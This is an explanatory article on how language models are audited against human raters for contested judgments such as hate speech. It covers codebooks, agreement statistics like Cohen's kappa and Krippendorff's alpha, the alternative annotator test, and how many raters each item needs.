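# Auditing Language Models Against Human Judgment on Contested Content

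## What it means to audit a language model against people

An audit of a language model against human judgment systematically compares the model's verdicts or answers with the judgments people make about the same material. Researchers, companies and outside critics carry out such audits on questions that have no agreed list of correct answers, such as whether a comment is hateful, whether an answer about taxes leans left or right, or whether the person in a story acted wrongly. In most testing of language models, by contrast, the tester has an answer key and counts how often the model's output matches it.

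Suppose the same model is given two items. The first is a word problem that asks how many rolls a baker has left after making four trays of twelve and selling thirty. The answer is 18. If the model gives 20, it is wrong, and anyone can check this by redoing the sum. The second item is a comment under a photograph of a Pride march, "the dykes look great this year", which the model labels hateful.

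Whether that label is wrong depends on facts that were not part of the sum. "Dyke" is an old insult for lesbians that many lesbians now use of themselves, which linguists call reclamation. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) distinguishes two such uses, camaraderie inside the group and pride in belonging to it. The same comment is probably affectionate from a lesbian talking about her friends, but probably not from a man who came to jeer. In the data behind *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), raters found 15.5% of slur uses harmful when the speaker belonged to the group and 82.4% when the speaker did not. Members of a group can also feel differently about a reclaimed word. So an auditor who says the model got the comment wrong has to say according to whom, under what definition, and with what knowledge of the speaker.

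### The basic terms

The march comment is contested content, meaning material on which informed, attentive people give different verdicts. The words "informed" and "attentive" exclude disagreements that disappear on a second look, such as when tired people get different answers to the same sum.

The auditor compares the model with a human reference instead of an answer key. The human reference consists of people's judgments and a record of who gave them and under what instructions. The people who judge the items are raters (often called "annotators" or "coders"). Their written instructions form the codebook, and a social media platform's content policy serves the same purpose. Auditors often reduce several raters' judgments to a majority label, the most common verdict. If three out of five raters call the march comment hateful, the majority label is "hateful", and the data no longer include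 the other two raters' disagreement.

A codebook reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts in the field use a detailed codebook to classify 445 published language-model benchmarks. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

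Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit in *AI auditing* as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its aim. The auditors must work separately from the team that built the system, though they may belong to the same company. The target must be a specific system, and somebody must be able to use the result in a judgment about it. Birhane and colleagues therefore left out academic papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract. Many comparisons of models with people would probably fail the accountability condition too, but researchers commonly use "audit" in a looser sense that includes them.

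One stage of an audit is naming the standard to audit against. Auditors sometimes have a precise one, such as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Others have only a set of broad principles. When the content is contested, people also disagree about which standard to use.

### Construct validity

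Even a careful comparison can measure the wrong thing. Hatefulness, political slant and moral judgment are constructs, theoretical quantities that can't be measured directly the way height can. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its original formulation to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. The two core checks in that formulation were that different measures of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity) and that measures of different constructs should give different results (discriminant validity).

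A model that flags every comment containing the word "dyke" would agree with the raters nearly all the time on a dataset made up mostly of insults. It would still be detecting the word rather than hatred, which would become clear when it wrongly flagged the march comment.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a scheme from political science to show where such failures enter. The scheme starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term. The researcher narrows this to an explicit definition, builds instruments to apply it (instructions, raters, scoring rules), and then obtains the measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher picks the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and lists linguistic patterns that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal, an object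 or a disease. Raters then count the patterns in each of the model's outputs, and the researcher adds up the counts.

A colleague points out that the list contains no common slurs. People with disabilities add that it also omits being called "inspirational", a pattern they know well. Both objections concern the definition, so more careful counting would not answer them. The practical reason to keep the definition separate from the instruments is that people who could never inspect a scoring script can still say what the definition leaves out.

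Bean and colleagues found that the problem is widespread. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 78.2% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

Wallach and colleagues note that even "mathematical reasoning" has several disputed meanings, and that scores on some tests of it correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. So it can be doubtful that a high score shows reasoning, even when 18 is the right number of rolls. For the march comment, the right answer to the item itself is also in doubt.

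### Who judges what

Three activities are easy to confuse because each involves a model, some text and a judgment.

A model can judge content, as when it receives the march comment and returns a label. The auditor then compares that label with the raters' verdicts on the same comment. Platforms use models this way for moderation, and researchers use them to sort large collections of text. Bean and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o mini screen 2,189 articles for their review and checked its decisions against human labels on 50 of them. The model's F1 score, which penalises both wrongly included and wrongly excluded articles, was 84%.

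People can judge a model's output. For example, a model writes an answer about gun control, and readers report which way they think it leans. This reported lean is the perceived slant. The readers' responses are the measurement, because the model hasn't assigned a label that could be marked right or wrong.

Developers also use models to grade other models, because a model judge is cheaper and faster than a person. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a model judge for at least part of the scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. A model judge's grades are evidence about human opinion only if someone has compared them with people's grades on sufficiently similar material.

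A model that does well at one of these activities may do poorly at the others. For example, it could agree closely with raters about which comments are hateful and still write answers that half its readers find slanted.

### How such an audit differs from a benchmark

*DICE* (Shrivastava and Aoyagui, 2025) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset with a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. A typical example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the one about the rolls. Bean and colleagues break it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering the problems in a few words), and a metric (an exact match with the key). Of the benchmarks in their review, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used it alone.

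| | Technical benchmark | Audit against people |
|---|---|---|
| Where the standard comes from | An answer key that the makers fix in advance | A human reference: particular people working under particular instructions |
| What an error is | An output that differs from the key | A departure from the reference, for which the model, the raters or the codebook may be responsible |
| Best possible score | 100%, if the key has no mistakes | Roughly the level at which people agree with one another |
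| Whether the choice of people matters | Very little: competent checkers reach the same answer | A great deal: other raters may produce another result for the same model |
| Whether the standard changes over time | The correct answers stay put | Usage, attitudes and policies shift, and the reference can go out of date |

Readers misread the row on the best possible score more than any other. In the slur data described above, raters agreed on whether a post was harmful 83% of the time when the speaker was inside the group and 69.5% of the time when the speaker was outside it. A model that matched individual raters on 70% of the outsiders' posts would agree with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other, even though 70% would be a mediocre score on a school exam. Auditors call the level of agreement among people the human ceiling.

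Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds of people who could judge text in their study of demeaning language. They could use sociolinguists, who know the linguistic patterns, members of the demeaned groups, who know how the language affects them, or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who cost the least but may need more training. All of them need a definition of what they are judging. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, gave crowdworkers only high-level definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding, and could disagree, for instance, over whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

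Benchmarks age when models reach near-perfect scores or the questions leak into the training data, because the test no longer helps distinguish between models. The answer to an arithmetic question, for example, remains correct. But a human reference can become outdated even if the data hasn't changed, because a group has taken up a word it used to resent or a platform has rewritten its policy.

Auditing a model against people uses a different standard from testing it against an answer key, and a test's name does not always show which standard it uses. Chatbot Arena is called a benchmark, but it has no answer key and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Shrivastava and Aoyagui leave accuracy off their list of qualities that matter in every use of a language model because, they argue, many uses have no well-defined correct answer.

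### Where the practice came from

The oldest source of this approach is content analysis, the systematic classification of newspapers, broadcasts and other messages, which the American social scientist Bernard Berelson set out in a 1952 handbook. Codebooks and coders come from this tradition. Wallach and colleagues refer to it when they note that social scientists have measured disputed concepts such as ideology and media bias for more than fifty years.

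Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace this use of the word "audit" to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. These audits have little in common with financial auditing besides the name. In a later variant, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under the names "Emily" and "Lakisha", assign the names at random, and count the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms from the outside in a similar way. Their concern had a precedent. American Airlines once ran a reservation system that listed its own flights first, and its president told Congress that the airline had built the system for that purpose.

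Researchers running a résumé audit do not need to judge how good the applicant is, because the two résumés are equivalent and any systematic difference in replies counts against the employers. An auditor of contested content can use the same method by changing only the group that a comment mentions. This can reveal unequal treatment, but a model that called both versions hateful would pass even if neither was.

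Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology and how it affects them, contributed methods for finding out how people perceive a system. In their tutorial *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies*, Blodgett, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced language researchers to the field's methods, which include field studies, laboratory studies, surveys and simulated evaluations. They warned that researchers have to trade realism against cost.

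The same community started a regular workshop, Human-centered Evaluation and Auditing of Language Models (HEAL), at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The first HEAL workshop (2024) met in Honolulu on 12 May 2024 to address what its organisers called an "evaluation crisis". The second met in Yokohama on 26 April 2025 under the theme "mind the context" and asked participants to work on evaluation in specific settings (Microsoft, 2025). The third was listed for 15 April 2026 with the theme "AI Agents-in-the-Loop" (CHI 2026, 2025). Practitioners were by then handing parts of the evaluation to AI agents, and the organisers wanted to know how to divide the work between agents and people and how to evaluate the evaluators.

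### Four views of the standard

None of this settles whether the model mislabelled the march comment, and people who work on the question hold four views on how to decide. The first is that the model errs when its label departs from a clear written rule. The second is that its answers should reflect the full range of human judgments, including how many people find the comment hateful and which people do. The third is that readers and affected groups should decide, in this case above all lesbians. The fourth is that a good label is one the model can support with sound reasons and would apply equally to similar comments, however many people disagree.

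## How such an audit is designed and scored

Auditors follow much the same order whichever of these views they hold. They decide what people should judge, pick the items, recruit raters, write their instructions, choose a question format, put the same items to the model, and compare the answers. Many of the choices made before scoring affect how well the model does. Suppose an auditor is worried that a model that removes or keeps comments on a platform mishandles reclaimed slurs like the one in the march comment.

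### The concept and the items

The auditor has to choose one question and define its terms, because the march comment could get different answers to "Is this hateful?", "Does this break the platform's rule on slurs?" and "Would this hurt a lesbian who read it?" Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe a tension at this step. A mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, gives the same result whoever applies it but usually misses the concept, while a rule that leaves more to the reader gets closer to the concept but leads to more disagreement.

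The simplest way to choose items is to sample at random from the material the model will be used on. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the text classification in 14 political science studies and drew 100 random texts for each. A random sample supports claims about the whole collection, but it is a poor way to study reclaimed slurs because a hundred random comments might not include any. Auditors therefore also search for borderline items.

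One method is to run several models and send people the texts on which the models differ. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this because, across 13 models, the disagreement was concentrated on texts that also divided their three human coders. But this method won't find a comment that every model gets wrong in the same way. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five models and three people rate answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the models' scores correlated with one another at 0.356 and people's scores at 0.357, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.207. Auditors can also look for mistakes in user complaints and successful appeals.

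Adding borderline comments changes the overall score. Suppose the model agrees with raters on 95% of ordinary comments and 60% of borderline ones. In a sample that is half borderline, agreement is 77.5%. On a platform where 1% of comments are borderline, it would be almost 95%. Each figure is correct for its own mix of comments, so the auditor should report the two kinds separately or weight the results by each kind's real share of the platform.

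### The raters

The choice of raters can make the same model look better or worse. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judgments in 20 datasets. Where people had given graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts, so an auditor who hires non-experts to save money may get a flattering result. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features that models also pick up.

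*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using at least three raters, experts where possible. With only two, the auditor mostly learns which rater the model resembles.

Some online raters now use chatbots. If enough of them paste the comments into a model and copy its answer, the auditor is comparing one model with another and reporting the result as agreement with people. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the crowdworkers who summarised research abstracts for them had used a language model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants on an online research platform admitted using one for open-ended questions. Model-written answers were also more uniform and more positive, particularly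 about social groups, which is a serious problem when studying disagreement.

Both studies concerned writing, so their percentages can't be applied directly to labelling. Choosing a label takes one click, so raters gain less by asking a chatbot, but a copied label also leaves the auditor no prose to check.

Auditors can ask raters not to use chatbots and make it harder to do so. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues found that combining such requests with obstacles like disabling copy and paste cut estimated use roughly in half, from about 30%. Attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch careless raters, help less than they used to. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of them. Auditors are therefore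 safer using raters they know or can watch at work for at least part of the human reference. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, coded their texts themselves, alongside 165 crowdworkers.

### The instructions

If people and the model receive different instructions, the auditor can't tell whether their answers differ because of judgment or because of the instructions. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore gave models the original human instructions wherever these were still available, adding only that the model should answer with one of the allowed labels and give no explanation.

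Nakamura and colleagues wrote a seven-part codebook for each study. Each one assigned the reader a role, defined the topic, described the study and its data, defined the categories, gave rules for applying them, fixed the wording of the labels, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The three human coders did not discuss hard cases. Discussion would probably have raised their agreement, but it would also have given them shared interpretations that the models did not have.

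This rule is sensible for comparing people and models on equal terms. It is less suitable for testing whether a model could join a trained moderation team, because members of such a team discuss hard cases. For that purpose, the better reference is the team's judgment after training, and the auditor should include as much of that training as possible in the model's instructions.

### The question format

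The most common format is a single label, such as "remove" or "keep". It is quick and matches the decision a platform has to make, but it doesn't record how certain the rater was.

A scale records more than a yes-or-no label. The Stanford toxicity dataset, for example, has five levels from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". Auditors often score scales with a rank correlation, which measures whether the model and the raters put items in a similar order. A model can score well on this measure even if it gives every comment a 2 or a 3. In one of the datasets that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, the typical model's scores had less than half the spread of people's. Auditors therefore need to check spread separately, especially if the platform acts on everything above a certain score.

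In a paired comparison, the rater sees two items and picks one or declares a tie. Picking the better of two answers about gun control is easier than giving each a mark out of ten. But the result is only relative, so the preferred answer may just be the less slanted of two very slanted ones. People also disagree a great deal about such preferences. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most of its datasets of preferences between generated outputs, people's agreement beyond chance was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

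Raters can also mark every answer they consider reasonable, instead of having to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call the first format a response set and the second forced choice. They address cases where more than one rating of an item may be correct, which they call rating indeterminacy.

Forcing raters to choose one label can produce the same result for two comments they judge differently. Suppose 100 raters judge each comment. For the first, 40 consider only "toxic" reasonable and 60 consider only "not toxic" reasonable. For the second, 30 accept only "toxic", 30 accept only "not toxic", and 40 accept either. If a quarter of those 40 choose "toxic" when forced, both comments get 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 for "not toxic". With response sets, which record every label a rater considers reasonable, 40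 raters accept "toxic" for the first comment and 70 for the second. A platform that removes comments when at least half of raters accept "toxic" would therefore keep the first and remove the second.

Models and people may also resolve such doubts differently. If people lean towards "not toxic" when torn and a model leans towards "toxic", they will seem to disagree even if they find the same answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate toxicity and compared ways of choosing the best one. The model they chose with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one reasonable answer. An easier remedy for a yes/no question is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

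A conjoint design varies the items instead of the answer options. The auditor builds comments from several features and draws each feature at random. In the slur audit, these might be the word ("dyke" or "lesbian"), the speaker (a lesbian, a man, or unknown), and the person addressed (a friend or a stranger). Raters and the model then judge many random combinations. Suppose raters remove 55% of the comments with a male speaker and 20% of those with a lesbian speaker. The other features balance out on average because they are random, so the speaker's effect is 35 percentage points. If the model's verdicts shift by only 5 points with the speaker but by 60 with the word, they depend mostly on the word and little on who used it. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out the statistics behind this calculation in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) and named the result the average marginal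 component effect.

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) used the method in *Resolving Content Moderation Dilemmas between Free Speech and Harmful Misinformation*. They asked 2,564 Americans whether to remove posts containing misinformation and whether to penalise the accounts. People were more willing to act when the misinformation had severe consequences or the account had posted misinformation before. The account holder's party and number of followers made little or no difference.

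Conjoint designs are useful mainly because they reveal such patterns, which an overall score wouldn't. Their weakness is that an average effect can hide how attributes interact. The word "dyke" might not change judgments when a lesbian uses it but change them a lot when a stranger does, and the average effect would describe neither case. Combining attributes at random can also produce comments that nobody would write.

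### Putting the items to the model

Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, so a single run can mislead. It can't show, for example, that a model answers "remove" in only six runs out of ten. Guerdan and colleagues sample each model repeatedly on the same item and estimate how often it gives each answer.

Auditors also vary the prompt, which can inflate a model's score if they try several and report only the best result. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, using a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human rater. With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best method for each model, the number rose to 95. Part of that increase may be real, since some prompts explain a task better. But trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. An auditor can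 avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring the model on another.

Some models refuse to answer, or they explain the issue without giving a verdict. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable answers with labels drawn at random from the dataset, so that every model had the same number of judgments. This moves a model's agreement towards chance, and it matters most for contested content, because usable answers were particularly scarce on toxicity and safety. A model that refuses half the items and one that guesses on half could then get similar scores, although they would affect a platform very differently. Reporting the refusal rate beside the score is clearer. The auditor should also record the model's version and the date, since a company can retrain or withdraw a model.

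### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest score is the share of items on which two judges agree. But two judges who remove few comments will often agree just because both keep nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Take two raters who judge 100 comments. Both remove the same 20 and both keep the same 60. They split the other 20 evenly, so that each removes 10 comments the other keeps. They agree on 80 comments, or 0.80. Each rater removes 30% of the comments and keeps 70%. If they did so at random, they would both remove 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and both keep 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they would agree on 0.58 by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

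kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. In the example, the raters disagree on 0.20 of the comments. Their 200 labels include 60 removals and 140 keeps, and two labels drawn from that pool differ with a probability of 0.422. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.422, or 0.53. The two measures give nearly the same value here, but alpha also works with more than two raters, with scales, and when some raters skipped some items, so auditors with large, incomplete datasets tend to prefer it.

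Both measures depend on how common each label is. Suppose the two raters again agree on 80 comments, but this time they keep all 80, and each removes 10 that the other keeps. Chance agreement is now 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. Raw agreement is unchanged, but kappa reflects that the raters never agreed on a removal. Because kappa depends on the mix of labels, a kappa from a sample full of borderline comments is not comparable with one from a random sample.

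A kappa or alpha of about 0.5 isn't unusual for contested content. Omar and colleagues report alphas between 0.2 and 0.6 among humans for many subjective tasks, including irony, safety and moral judgment. These measures compare verdicts item by item. To compare the whole spread of opinion, an auditor can instead measure the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one.

### Why beating the human ceiling can mislead

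Auditors usually take a model that scores near the human ceiling to be about as good as a person. A score above the ceiling doesn't show that the model is better than a person, though auditors usually interpret it that way.

If 60% of people would say "keep" and 40% "remove" for each comment in a set, two people drawn at random both say "keep" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say "remove" with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. A model that always outputs "keep" agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It exceeds the human ceiling of 52% by 8 points because its output always matches the majority, which requires no better understanding of the comments.

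Suppose 60% of people would give one answer to an item, 40% would give another, and the model always gives the majority answer. If the auditor first reduces the raters to a majority label, the gap between the model's score and an individual person's grows. The model's accuracy is then 100%, while a person's is 60% on average, even though the model never gives the answer that 40% of people would give.

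Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A platform that must make one decision per comment may well want the majority's verdict, and a model that reliably gives it is useful. But the score isn't evidence that the model represents the range of people's views, or that the majority is right.

Comparing the model and the people against different references also distorts the result. Averaging several raters cancels out some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to predict than any one rater. Mukherjee and colleagues show this with ratings of whether an answer fulfilled its task. People's scores correlated with one another at 0.474, while the models' scores correlated with individual people's at 0.418. The same model scores correlated at 0.519 with the average of all three raters, which made the models seem to have overtaken people.

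Mukherjee and colleagues score models and people against a matched reference. The auditor sets one rater aside, averages the others, and scores both the model and the held-out person against that average, then repeats this for each rater. The paper reports the results as angles, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.49 for the models and 0.55 for the held-out people on task fulfilment, and about 0.25 and 0.43 on whether the language was acceptable. The models came close to people on task fulfilment, which has a checkable answer, but fell well short on the more subjective question of acceptable language.

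Matching makes the comparison fair, but the score still rewards a model for always siding with the majority. In the 60/40 example, if the model and a held-out person were both scored against the same single rater, the model would agree with that rater 60% of the time and the person 52%.

### The alternative annotator test

After a matched comparison, the auditor still has to decide how closely the model must match human raters. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The following example uses 100 comments and three raters, Ana, Ben and Chloe.

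1. Set Ana aside. For each comment, work out what share of the remaining raters agree with the model and what share agree with Ana.
2. Count the comments on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. Suppose the counts are 85 and 88, or 0.85 and 0.88.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because human raters cost more. With an allowance of 0.15, the model has to beat 0.73.
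4. Test whether the model's lead over that reduced figure could be luck. In this example, a lead as large as 0.85 against 0.73 would occur about 1% of the time if the model had no real lead.
5. Repeat with Ben and then Chloe set aside, and apply a correction for having run three tests.
6. Count the raters the model has beaten. If it has beaten at least half of them, which here means two, it passes.

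The allowance strongly affects the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The allowance is largest for experts because they are the most expensive to replace. In their ten datasets, nearly every model failed with an allowance below 0.05 and passed with one above 0.3. A pass therefore means little unless the auditor states and justifies the allowance, preferably before seeing the results.

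The test also rewards majority answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score. If a rater gave the majority answer, the rater and the model tie. If the rater gave another answer, setting the rater aside removes a vote from that answer and none from the majority's, so the model does at least as well as the rater.

Another problem is that lopsided labels can make a weak model look good. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, raters gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. An otherwise weak model passed the test for consistency because it also gave top marks most of the time, while the other models did so only about 30% of the time. Weak raters can have the same effect, so Calderon and colleagues ask auditors to publish how well the raters agreed with one another.

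The test assumes that the same few people judge the same items, which is rare in large crowdsourced datasets. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the original test, designed a successor for those datasets. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how far alpha falls. By default, disagreement may grow by up to 10%, so if the human alpha is 0.5, alpha may fall to 0.45 with the model's labels included. The model passes if the drop is smaller than this limit with enough statistical confidence.

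Omar and colleagues checked the successor test on one image dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where there is a right answer, but it can't show that passing means the same thing for contested content. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters.

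A model can also pass despite fitting some raters poorly. On a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx raters. For studies of differing perspectives, they suggest either testing each group separately or failing models that raise agreement too much as well as those that lower it. The second rule would catch a model that always gives the majority's answer, if the effect is large enough.

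### More items or more raters

An auditor who can pay for 1,000 judgments could have one person judge each of 1,000 comments, or 20 people judge each of 50. Researchers usually collect three to five judgments per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that this is too few. They fitted simulations to seven datasets and measured how often an experiment would tell a better model from a slightly worse one. For many common scores, even five to ten judgments per item weren't enough to do this reliably. With a fixed budget, it could be better to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 judgments on each.

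Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this work to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Across five datasets, they also found that adding raters improved reliability more than adding items. A total of 1,000 judgments or fewer was often enough, as long as more than ten people judged each item. Adding raters helped most for scores that compare the full spread of answers.

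*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that having one person rate each document ranked systems more consistently than having two people rate half as many documents. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this study compared one rating per document with two, whereas the simulations found their gains at ten or more. The study also aimed to rank systems, and disagreement over any single document matters less for that purpose.

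Later simulations support the view that the best number of judgments per item depends on the score and the material. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) compared a good simulated model with a copy that had 30% of its answers randomly altered. On the chatbot safety conversations, a score based on the spread of answers could distinguish the two with 1,000 judgments in total, at 100 per conversation. Accuracy against the majority label required 5,000, at 40 per conversation. On a set of social media comments, accuracy worked best with a single judgment per comment.

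At 100 judgments per conversation, 1,000 judgments cover only ten conversations. That may be enough when the worse model errs at random, as it did in the simulation. But a real model might fail only on reclaimed slurs, and ten conversations could easily include none. To find that kind of failure, an auditor first needs enough conversations of every relevant type, and can then use any remaining judgments to add raters per conversation.

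An audit's final score is uncertain because other items and other raters would have given a different one. Many audits account only for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. Auditors commonly estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of items from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the score might vary. To account for the raters too, auditors also draw a new sample of raters each time, keeping each person's judgments together.

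Keeping each rater's judgments together matters because one strict rater may judge hundreds of comments, and those judgments are not independent evidence. Pandita and colleagues found that ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. On the safety conversations, the p-value for a difference in accuracy (the chance of seeing such a large difference if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when they accounted for who made each judgment. On the social media comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20, the same adjustment raised the number of judgments needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Auditors can make this adjustment only if the data include an anonymous identifier for each rater, which many public datasets leave out.

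## The view that a clear written rule should be the standard

Supporters of a written rule argue that a platform needs one decision per comment. If someone complains about the march comment, the platform has to keep or remove it, even if its raters split three to two. Supporters also argue that people who apply a precise rule mostly reach the same verdict, and that the platform can use any remaining disagreement to find which part of the rule to rewrite.

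Suppose a platform bans slurs but exempts people who use a slur about their own group. Its raters agree on most comments but split over the march comment, because they can't tell who posted it. The platform can then add a default for unknown speakers, such as leaving the comment up unless it insults a particular person. Raters and users would then both know whether such a comment is allowed.

On this view, raters help the auditor work out what the rule implies, but they can misapply it. If the model disagrees with the raters, the auditor checks the rule to see whether the model or the raters misapplied it.

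### Applying a rule and reporting an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) separated and named two kinds of labelling that datasets often mix. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written rule and set aside their own opinions. In descriptive labelling, they report their own views. A company that wants a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two, but they criticise datasets whose makers never chose between them, because the labels then reflect neither one belief applied consistently nor a survey of many beliefs.

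Disagreement also means something different depending on whether raters apply a rule or report their own views. Under a rule, it means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and somebody should fix the problem. Raters who report their own views may disagree because they hold different beliefs, so a low kappa is not a sign of bad data.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group judge the same 200 Twitter posts. Agreement among raters who said whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached a kappa of 0.20. Among raters who decided whether it met the criteria in a detailed set of guidelines, kappa was 0.78. A control group applied only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15. Asking raters to apply set criteria increased agreement only when the criteria were detailed.

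The experiment is good evidence that a detailed rule can increase agreement between people, but it can't show that the rule is good, because a blanket ban on the word "dyke" would also produce near-perfect agreement.

### People and models with the same codebook

If precise rules work for people, they might work for models too. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by giving their 13 models and three human coders the same codebooks for the 14 political science studies described earlier. From each study they took one yes/no question, such as whether a text was about taxes or used moral rhetoric.

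How much people agreed with each other varied widely by concept. Krippendorff's alpha among the three coders was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. Models agreed more with people in the studies where people agreed more with each other. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the human alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against people. In the other seven, the human alpha averaged 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

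Nakamura and colleagues also checked whether models and people had trouble with the same texts. They set one coder aside, checked whether the other two agreed, and compared each model with the coder set aside. In the seven higher-agreement studies, the models matched that coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. In the lower-agreement studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

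With only two labels, a coder whose colleagues have split always ends up on the majority side. The 66% therefore means that the models sided with the majority about two-thirds of the time on texts that divided people, compared with half the time for a coin toss. Because the models also disagreed with one another most on these texts, Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebooks, and that an auditor shouldn't automatically count a mismatch with a human label as the model's mistake.

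They then rewrote the codebook for one study, on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because they couldn't keep track of the longer instructions.

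The study's main weakness is that the three coders were its authors. All three were doctoral students at Harvard, they knew the hypotheses, and they reclassified texts they had already seen using a codebook they had just rewritten. Some of the rise to 0.64 may come from that shared experience, but the experience can't explain why the models also improved or why the clearer codebook helped crowd workers. GPT-5.5 helped draft the original codebooks and was one of the models under test, which could have favoured models. However, the main results held in three further papers that came with their own codebooks.

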